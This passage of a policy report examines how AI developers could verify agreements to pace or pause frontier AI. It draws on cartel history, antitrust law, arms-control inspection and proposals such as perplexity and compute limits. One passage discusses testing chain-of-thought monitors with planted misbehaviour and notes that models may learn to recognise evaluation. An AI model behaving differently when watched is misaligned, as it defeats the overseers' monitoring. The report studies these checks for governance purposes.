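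Members who wanted to depart from a rule were expected to announce it first, which gave the others time to respond. A shared commitment between AI developers would need a similar notice period.

These practices ruled out some efficient arrangements. The Institute refused to let buyers in Buffalo receive sugar by barge, which suited them better, because refiners could hide a discount in the barge freight. Developers might likewise have to give up efficient arrangements that are hard to monitor, such as moving chips freely between serving customers and training models.

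### How long cartels last and why they end

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 percent of them, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Many others survived occasional cheating by their members.

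Cartels that the authorities never caught are missing from the sample, as are many that collapsed too quickly to attract attention. The same economists' earlier survey of many studies, *What determines cartel success?* (2006), put the average duration at about five years. It found two distinct groups, cartels that fail quickly and cartels that last many years.

About a third of the 81 cartels had a scheme to compensate members when sales differed from the plan, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up. Levenstein and Suslow write, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." But members probably retaliate more when a cartel is already in trouble, so this does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels. Both results fit the Sugar Institute's preference for small, matching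 responses.

Cartel members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep to an agreement, as the repeated-game calculation predicts. A developer running out of money would probably be a poor partner for the same reason.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities break up cartels partly by offering leniency, which makes each member worry that another will confess first. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has given automatic immunity from criminal fines and prison to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins. Applications then rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Commission began a similar program in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

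Members still confess when it suits them. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, revealed a cartel in methionine, another feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a cartel in the chemical methylglucamine, where it and one other company controlled the entire world market. Shell confessed to a wax cartel in March 2005, weeks after a meeting in Hamburg had failed to agree on prices.

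Leniency applications also aren't the most common way authorities learn of a cartel. In 29 of the 81 cases, the investigation began without a leniency application, a related case or a customer's complaint. Whistleblowers prompted the lysine and citric acid investigations.

An agreement between AI developers could use the same idea to expose breaches, but only if more than one company knew about them. A developer that trained a forbidden model on rented chips would share the secret with its cloud provider. If both had paid deposits, the first to report the training run could get its money back. If a developer used its own chips, no other company would be involved, so only its staff could reveal the breach.

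The agreement could also return part of a deposit to a developer that confessed to a breach. But a generous refund might encourage a developer to cheat, finish the model and then confess. Levenstein and Suslow cite a similar finding that partial leniency can make cartels more stable.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cartel members could learn a lot about each other's price cuts from customers. Stigler calculated that if each customer has a 1 percent chance of revealing a price cut to a rival, rivals have a 63 percent chance of learning about a cut offered to 100 customers. A secret training run has no customers who could reveal it until the developer sells the model, which could be months later or never.

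Harrington and Skrzypacz also note that a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but cannot prove that it made no other sales. Negative commitments are hard to verify for the same reason. Cartels never solved this problem and instead relied on incentives to report truthfully. The incentive in the paper's model would not work for a promise to stop training. A cartel's customers buy roughly the same amount whether or not members cheat, so a low reported total is a sign of lying. If developers have agreed to stop large training runs, honest reports would also show a low total.

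The full compute account described earlier would probably solve this problem, because its total, unlike a total of training runs alone, should always match the developer's capacity. To hide a training run, a developer would have to label it as something else, much as refiners could label good sugar as damaged, so an auditor would only have to check the labels.

Cheating in cartels was also usually small enough to make up for. A member that sold 7,000 tons too many could buy 7,000 tons from the others. Similarly, a developer that exceeded a quarterly compute limit by 10 percent could use 10 percent less than the limit in the next quarter. But if a secret run produced a breakthrough, the developer could not give up what it had learned, and its rivals might not be able to match it for months. As with the decisive lead in the earlier calculation, the threat of future retaliation would not be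 enough to deter cheating.

A cartel also sees thousands of sales a year, while a developer may start only a few large training runs. Its rivals would have too few observations to detect cheating from statistical patterns, so they would need strong evidence about each run.

Stigler expected firms to cooperate more easily on something clearly defined, such as a price, than on "directions of research". A limit on compute or an earliest start date for training is much more like a sales quota than a promise to develop AI responsibly is.

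The cartel practices that carry over best to AI developers are using common figures and discussing suspected cheating before retaliating. An auditor can check every developer's records against the same definitions, as the Swiss auditors did for citric acid, and the developers can meet to establish whether an apparent breach was a misunderstanding. But a cheater could use that time to finish training. The developers could agree to pause a suspected training run while they discuss it, which would delay an honest company by only a few days.

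AI developers would not necessarily benefit from seeing each other's figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017) show in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that some cartels in which each firm keeps to its own home market can earn more when members do not observe each other's actions. One reason is that detailed information can help a member cheat more profitably. A developer that knew exactly how far behind its rivals were would also know when a breach would benefit it most. An intermediary could avoid this by reporting only whether each company is within the limit.

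Finally, even a cartel whose members all comply can lose to firms that never joined. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel gave up. While the Sugar Institute was keeping prices up, imports of refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of American consumption to almost 15 percent in 1933. Developers outside an agreement could similarly catch up while its members waited, however well the members monitored each other.

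## Does competition law allow rivals to check on each other?

Cartels used sales reports and compensation payments to hold members to their agreements, and this evidence later helped authorities convict them. AI developers that checked on each other would create similar records, and good intentions might not protect them.

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or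 limit output.

A joint pause resembles a limit on output, because the companies would agree to stop developing and releasing products that customers want. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright because they are so likely to harm competition. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the case would depend on which of the two tests the court applied, since no safety justification is likely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production.

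The NCAA case also gives developers their best argument for the milder test, the rule of reason. The Court applied it to limits on televised college football because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules. Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that courts may also hesitate to apply the stricter test to a type of arrangement they have little experience with. No court has much experience with AI pauses. But developers can sell models without agreeing on anything, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

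### Can safety justify the agreement?

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended the ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics by arguing that competing on price would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, so competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

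The engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, but a pause could apply only to models that had failed a safety test. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards such a pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry more about years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

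### Evidence of an agreement

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer that slows down by itself does not break it. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, not just evidence that several companies did the same thing.

Felstead argues that a pause works only if the companies commit to it, notify each other of dangerous results, verify compliance and punish cheating, but that all of these would help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The Supreme Court made a related distinction in its 1936 ruling against the Sugar Institute. Refiners could announce their prices but could not take joint steps to make each other stick to them.

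This problem is most serious for companies that have matched each other's pledges without a contract, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with embedded evaluators. If they matched pledges to slow down in the same way, they would defend themselves by arguing that each had acted alone, but that defence would be very weak once they had paid deposits and appointed someone to check on all of them. Companies that signed an open agreement would lose less by adding verification, because their agreement would already be public. Verification might even help them by showing that the pause was tied to measured danger.

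An unlawful agreement would also be hard to enforce. A developer that cheated and forfeited its deposit could argue in court that it owed nothing because the deal was illegal.

Public statements have already led to a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) of agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint quotes Amodei as writing that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman as saying that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the alleged victims are paying subscribers. The case looks weak on the public record because the companies endorsed slowing down without setting terms, but it shows that an actual agreement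 would quickly draw a lawsuit.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) is the most developed proposal for a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

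The proposal has four versions, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each:

| Version | What the developers do | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | All sign a contract to have their models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable risk that a court would find it illegal per se |
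| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure, even at another company | More defensible, but may still work like a joint limit on output |
| Legal requirement | Each pauses because the law says so | No violation |

The mutual auditor is the most interesting version for verification because the developers never sign anything with each other. A case about hotels gives this design some support. Several hotels had separately licensed the same pricing software. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that choosing the same supplier is not enough to break section 1 (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels used the supplier to coordinate with each other, so the court did not rule on it.

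However, according to the law firm Steptoe, the hotels won partly because the software did not pool their confidential data and they were free to ignore its recommendations. The mutual auditor, by contrast, would hold confidential test results from every developer, and its notices would require them all to stop. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, has since revived claims over shared pricing software, emphasizing non-public data and common recommendations (Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)). Felstead thinks the developers would have a better chance under the rule of reason with an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion.

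An auditor that checked each developer only against that developer's own rules, and published the results, would be legally safer still. No company would have to stop because a rival had failed a test. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators needs no coordination between competitors. But the companies would have no promises from each other to rely on.

### Sharing information

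Competitors can get into trouble by exchanging information even if they never agree to limit anything, because knowing each other's plans makes it easier to stop competing. American courts usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason. Some of the information that would help verify a promise is more sensitive than the rest:

- **Timing.** A company that knows no rival will release a model before June can delay its own or keep its prices up. Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of commercially sensitive information.
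- **Compute.** A developer's spare capacity shows how many more customers it could serve.
- **Capability.** Test results for an unreleased model tell rivals whether they need to hurry.
- **Threats.** A warning about a new way to bypass safeguards says little about anyone's business plans.

Developers face the least antitrust risk when they share warnings about threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, output, capabilities or release dates.

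For other data, companies can reduce the risk by using an independent third party, waiting before they share, and combining everyone's figures. Under their 1996 guidelines for health care, the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange that met certain conditions. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to cover at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25 percent, and nobody could be able to identify an individual provider's figures. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023, but the conditions are still a useful guide to reducing the risk.

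Verification needs nearly the opposite, because each rival wants current information about a particular company. Suppose five developers each promise to use at most 100 units of compute per quarter. If one uses 150 and the rest use 100, the published average is 110, so rivals can tell that someone broke the promise but not who. By the earlier calculation, waiting an extra quarter for the data would matter little in a patient industry but would eliminate deterrence near the end of a race.

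An intermediary that reported only whether each developer was within its limit would avoid most of this conflict. This would reduce the legal risk of exchanging information, but a court could still find the limit itself illegal.

### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers cooperation that falls short of an agreement. Regulators need to show only a "concerted practice" or an exchange of information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Matching pledges followed by private talks would therefore be riskier in Europe.

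Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers would say their case is different because they were holding back a dangerous technology, not one that would have protected the public. But the case shows that the Commission will punish a limit on innovation even without price fixing.

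In the EU, companies can justify an agreement that restricts competition if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. The EU also exempts some joint research, partly because consumers get new products sooner. Joint safety research could fit that reasoning, but a pause in AI development would delay products.

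### Who wants an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he mentioned mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety rather than slowing development, so Anthropic and OpenAI may not disagree about the law.

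Critics suspect that the leading companies want an antitrust exemption to protect their position. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Shared safety thresholds could have this effect, because a company that helps to set a threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes, as aicentral argues in *The "Safety" Cartel*.

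This suspicion has some basis in history. In 1969 American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment that they had been developing under a cooperative programme.

Others think companies can already cooperate on safety without a new law. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in 2026, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may bar the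 agencies from weighing safety against competition.

The claim that existing law is enough is convincing for joint testing and warnings about threats. It is much less convincing for an agreement to stop training, which Kanter's remark about legitimate collaboration does not clearly cover.

### What the agencies and Congress have done

The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market. Felstead doubts that the same limits would help frontier developers, whose combined share would probably be far higher. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and they took comments that spring. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber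 of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A developer could therefore lose its clearance partway through a pause. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop private plaintiffs from suing.

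Congress has considered narrower protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, but the bill was not yet law when the article appeared in September. The Banks–Schiff proposal would protect companies that warn each other about a model escaping control, but probably not companies that agree to stop training similar models.

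The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

### Why a legal mandate is different

If a law required every developer to pause when a model crossed a threshold, section 1 would largely stop being a problem, because developers would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other. An inspector could check them for the government, so they would not have to exchange sensitive data. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor would work this way. Companies could lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected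 joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims.

Government encouragement protects companies much less than a legal requirement does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The same reasoning would probably apply if the signatories of the White House Accord used their regular meetings to agree to slow down.

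No mandate to pause seems close. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification, but not to stop training. Its co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Even a law that required a pause would protect companies only for the length of pause it required. If it required 60 days and the developers privately agreed on 90, they could still face a lawsuit over the other 30.

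## Which agreements could be checked well enough to be worth signing?

If the law allowed developers to agree on a slower pace, they would still have to decide what to promise. A developer will give something up only in return for a promise it can confirm in time, and it often cannot confirm what it cares about most. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when the developers in a country, or worldwide, first build AI above a given level of ability. Nobody can measure the ability of a model that does not exist yet, so developers need a stand-in they can measure, such as the size of a training run.

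Parties can keep to a limit on something easy to check and still defeat the limit's purpose. In the SALT talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while they kept the agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the 1963 test-ban treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Radioactive fallout decreased, but both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

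An agreement that states only its purpose can't be checked. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". Most developers would probably accept that wording, but each would decide for itself whether its model was too powerful, and an inspector would have nothing to measure.

The New Indian Express argues that a speed limit on AI that improves itself would also be impossible to verify because, unlike missiles, which satellites can count, the rate of self-improvement can't be measured from anywhere. That is slightly too strong, because METR estimated Anthropic's pace from inside the company, though not precisely enough to enforce a limit. Amodei's own speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps because an inspector can check whether enough days have passed.

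### Catching a breach before it matters

Arms negotiators aimed for what they called adequate verification and never expected to catch every violation. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that verification met this standard if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. A few missiles hidden in a barn would break the treaty but would not change the military balance.

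Nitze was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Anthropic cites as a precedent for a verified pause. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. A factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, was hard to check. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside, and both left the factory in closed canisters.

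The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the factory for as long as 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans watched the gate, measured any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and could open eight canisters a year, but they could not enter the production halls. Later they had an X-ray machine that could tell the two missiles apart through the canister.

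The inspectors at the gate could have missed an undeclared factory or a hidden stock of old missiles. But the INF Treaty also banned test flights, which each side could observe from a distance, and no army would rely for long on missiles it could not test. Because the ban was complete, a single SS-20 leaving the factory was a violation, so neither side needed an exact count.

An auditor could monitor a data centre through its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, much as inspectors monitored the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory. Checking only jobs above an agreed size would protect most of the developer's secrets. This check would be weaker than the one at Votkinsk, because inspectors there could see the actual missiles, while the auditor would see only what the developer's software recorded.

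Nitze's test also sets a deadline for confirming a breach. Suppose a developer hides 50,000 chips in a larger fleet and trains a forbidden model in 66 days, as in the earlier example, then needs another 30 days of training and testing to make the model useful. If a rival needs 30 days to restart its own halted run, it must be sure of the breach by day 66. A weekly check of job records would find the run by day 7, and two weeks of argument about it would end by day 21. A quarterly report could arrive on day 90, which is too late.

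The deadline comes sooner if the cheater uses more chips. With 200,000 chips, the run takes about 17 days, and the rival has to be sure by then. The weekly check still works, but the two weeks of argument now take too long. The parties could shorten the argument, stop the suspected run while they argue, or keep their own runs ready to restart sooner.

### How much does a warning sign prove?

Suppose 5 percent of firms cheat, and a check flags 80 percent of the cheaters and 10 percent of the honest firms. Among 1,000 firms, the check would flag 40 of the 50 cheaters and 95 of the 950 honest firms. Only 40 of the 135 flagged firms, or about 30 percent, would have cheated.

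Now run a second, independent check with the same error rates on the 135 flagged firms. It flags 32 of the 40 cheats and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 honest firms. Two flags therefore mean about a 77 percent chance of cheating. The result depends heavily on how likely cheating seemed at the start:

| Chance of cheating before any check | After one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
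| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 30% | 77% | 96% |

A suspicious competitor might initially put the chance of cheating at 30 percent, while a neutral outsider might put it at 1 percent. After one flag, the competitor would be fairly sure of cheating and the outsider would still think it unlikely, though neither had made a mistake. Since the parties may never agree on what a flag means, they should decide in advance how to respond to one.

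Real checks are rarely independent. A satellite image, a thermal image and a power meter would all register the same large batch of permitted model tests. METR and Accenture could both reach a wrong conclusion about Anthropic if they read the same incomplete records. A developer that hides a run from one auditor would presumably try to hide it from the other too. Suppose the second check flags half of the honest firms that the first one flagged, and 90 percent of the cheats. A firm flagged by both checks then has only a 43 percent chance of being a cheat.

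A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. Scheduler records, signed staff statements and the electricity supplier's meter readings are independent sources of evidence about training runs. To evade all three checks, a developer would have to falsify the records, persuade its engineers to lie and disguise the power draw.

How the parties combine the checks also matters. If they act only when two independent checks both raise a flag, they catch 64 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 1 percent of honest developers. If one flag is enough, they catch 96 percent but wrongly accuse 19 percent. It seems better to let a single flag start an inspection and to require much stronger evidence for a penalty. Inspections would still be common, because with five honest developers each checked once a quarter, at least one would be flagged in 41 percent of quarters.

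### A limit on log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, as a new stand-in for ability, and use it to set shared limits. A tester takes a text the model has not seen in training, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability. The average over the whole text is the log-perplexity. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity on those three would be about 0.77, which is roughly as uncertain as choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

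Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its main test set. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the set as a fixed snapshot of company code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's scores have since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki reports that when OpenAI began using a model scoring about 0.76 in its mathematical tests, the model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems. He expects further abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

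He wants developers to commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that he hopes for successive limits later, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date.

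A perplexity limit has advantages over a compute limit. A more efficient training method lets a developer build a stronger model within a compute limit, but the stronger base model would still have a lower perplexity. A METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, according to thezvi. Developers can also track perplexity during pre-training and stop before they cross a limit, whereas tests of what a model can do usually have to wait until later training has brought out its abilities.

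Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Developers use different test texts and training data, the score does not correspond to any particular task, it does not reflect later improvements such as reasoning, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

Models are also hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's tokens average 4 bytes of text and company B's average 3. If A's model has a prediction loss of 0.80 nats per token and B's has 0.65, B seems well ahead, since lower is better. But A's loss is about 0.29 bits per byte and B's is 0.31, so A's model is the better predictor. Measuring loss in bits per byte would solve this problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested doing so. The companies would still need a shared test text.

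Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokens. But Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case, and he has endorsed publishing the scores but not agreed to a limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no reports of any other developer agreeing to the proposal.

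The gap in later training is the most serious weakness. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after the first stage and from models that reason before they answer. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted almost all of that progress. He also notes that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens after GPT-4.

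Companies report all of these figures themselves, and under a limit a company would want its score to look worse than it is. It could easily do this by mixing 3 percent random guessing into its model's predictions. That would raise the log-perplexity by about 0.03, so a model at 0.68 would score about 0.71 and comply with a limit that prohibits scores below 0.70. The developer could remove the guessing after the test. It could also submit an earlier copy of the model, or train on less of whatever kind of text the test contained.

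To prevent this, an auditor would have to run the test on the model's actual weights, using several kinds of secret text, and check that the same weights were in use. The protected computing described earlier could hide the weights from the auditor and the texts from the developer. Nobody has set up such a test for all frontier developers' models. Until someone does, published scores can show how fast one company is moving from model to model, but they can't prove that it has stayed within a limit.

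Anthropic has published no comparable scores. According to thezvi, the company has said it prefers tests of ability but has not named a specific measure. He adds that securities law may prevent it from publishing such scores until at least 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders both published their proposals eight days after Pachocki's post. OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the two principles behind this: AI's ability needs limits because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Altman wrote that the limits can rise as people gain confidence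 in safety measures and as human capabilities grow.

Rivals could not check the broader limit because no test measures how much smarter a model is than people. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The thresholds are more practical. OpenAI would set them using perplexity and other evaluations. The condition for passing the first would be monitorability, meaning how reliably people can notice when a model misbehaves.

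An auditor could test monitorability by planting misbehaviour in a model's work and counting how often the developer's monitor notices. If the monitor caught all 59 planted cases in a random sample, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of such cases. But real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the planted kind, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them. So a developer could pass the test honestly and still have a monitor that fails in use.

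Amodei addresses Congress instead of his competitors, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and pacing the frontier. Under the last of these, authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. InfoCom adds that Amodei wants binding rules because a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

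Regulators could confirm most of this through documents and site visits. They could compare the date of a risk assessment with the start of training in the job records, read the test results, and ask the evaluators whether they have the access the law requires. The thresholds would be as hard to check as OpenAI's, because the published accounts of Amodei's proposal also give no numbers for them.

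Developers could agree to a waiting period during which a new model may not help build its successor. A longer wait would do more for safety, but it would need faster and more intrusive checking. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. A company that ignored Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain about two weeks of progress over one that respected it. Competitors could probably tolerate that, so evidence that arrived a month late would be good enough to justify a penalty. A company that ignored a 90-day wait would gain three months, about the gap between the American frontier companies, and evidence that late would no longer be adequate.

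The exemptions weaken both versions. Tech Trenches objects that in Anthropic's trial, the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work and what counts as capabilities work. A competitor also can't treat Amodei's essays as a promise, because Anthropic's investor filing, as quoted by thezvi, states that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

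Congress might act sooner than seemed likely a few months ago. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist.

### Four agreements compared

The delays in this table are estimates. They assume that the developers admit an auditor who is allowed to tell the other parties whether each developer complied.

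| Agreement | Best evidence | Likely delay | Main gap | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | An outside tester's dated report | Days | Weak tests, and models that the developer uses only in-house | Few, mainly test results |
| Compute or perplexity limit | Job records for compute, a test on the actual weights for perplexity | One to four weeks | Better methods under a compute limit, later training under a perplexity limit | Size of runs, or strength of the base model |
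| Pause on large training runs | Weekly job records and signed statements from staff | About a week | Undeclared chips and many smaller runs | Spare capacity and schedules |
| Limit on internal use for AI research | Access logs, staff's questions to the model, interviews | Weeks to months | Forbidden work that staff label as safety research | Research plans and methods |

An agreement to test models before release is the easiest to check, and developers have little to lose by signing it. It also restrains them least, because a company could run a competent test and then release the model anyway, unless the agreement also listed the results that would rule out a release.

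A pause on large training runs is the best of the stricter options. Rivals can define it with a size limit and start and end dates, an auditor can check it every week, and a breach takes weeks to benefit the cheater. An embedded evaluator who reads every large job record would probably catch far more than the 67 percent of cheats that must be caught near the end of a race, provided the records are complete. Complete records are harder to get for chips rented abroad under another company's name than for the developers' own data centres, so the parties would need cloud providers to confirm what each developer rents.

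For a lasting limit, the two stand-ins, compute and perplexity, would work better together than separately. A developer that found a better method could build a stronger model within its compute limit, but the model's lower perplexity would reveal the improvement. A developer that did more later training would keep the same perplexity but use more compute, which would count against the limit if the limit included that training. A developer could still get past both checks with a better method for later training, so the parties would have to revise the numbers regularly.

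A limit on internal use isn't worth signing on its own today. The evidence is slow to gather and exposes more of the developer's work than the evidence for other agreements, and whether a use is forbidden depends on why staff ran the model. The limit becomes more practical if the developer keeps the new model on one restricted cluster and gives only named safety staff access during the waiting period. An auditor could then check who logged in without reading their work. The developer would lose some flexibility, and the named staff could still pass useful ideas to their colleagues.

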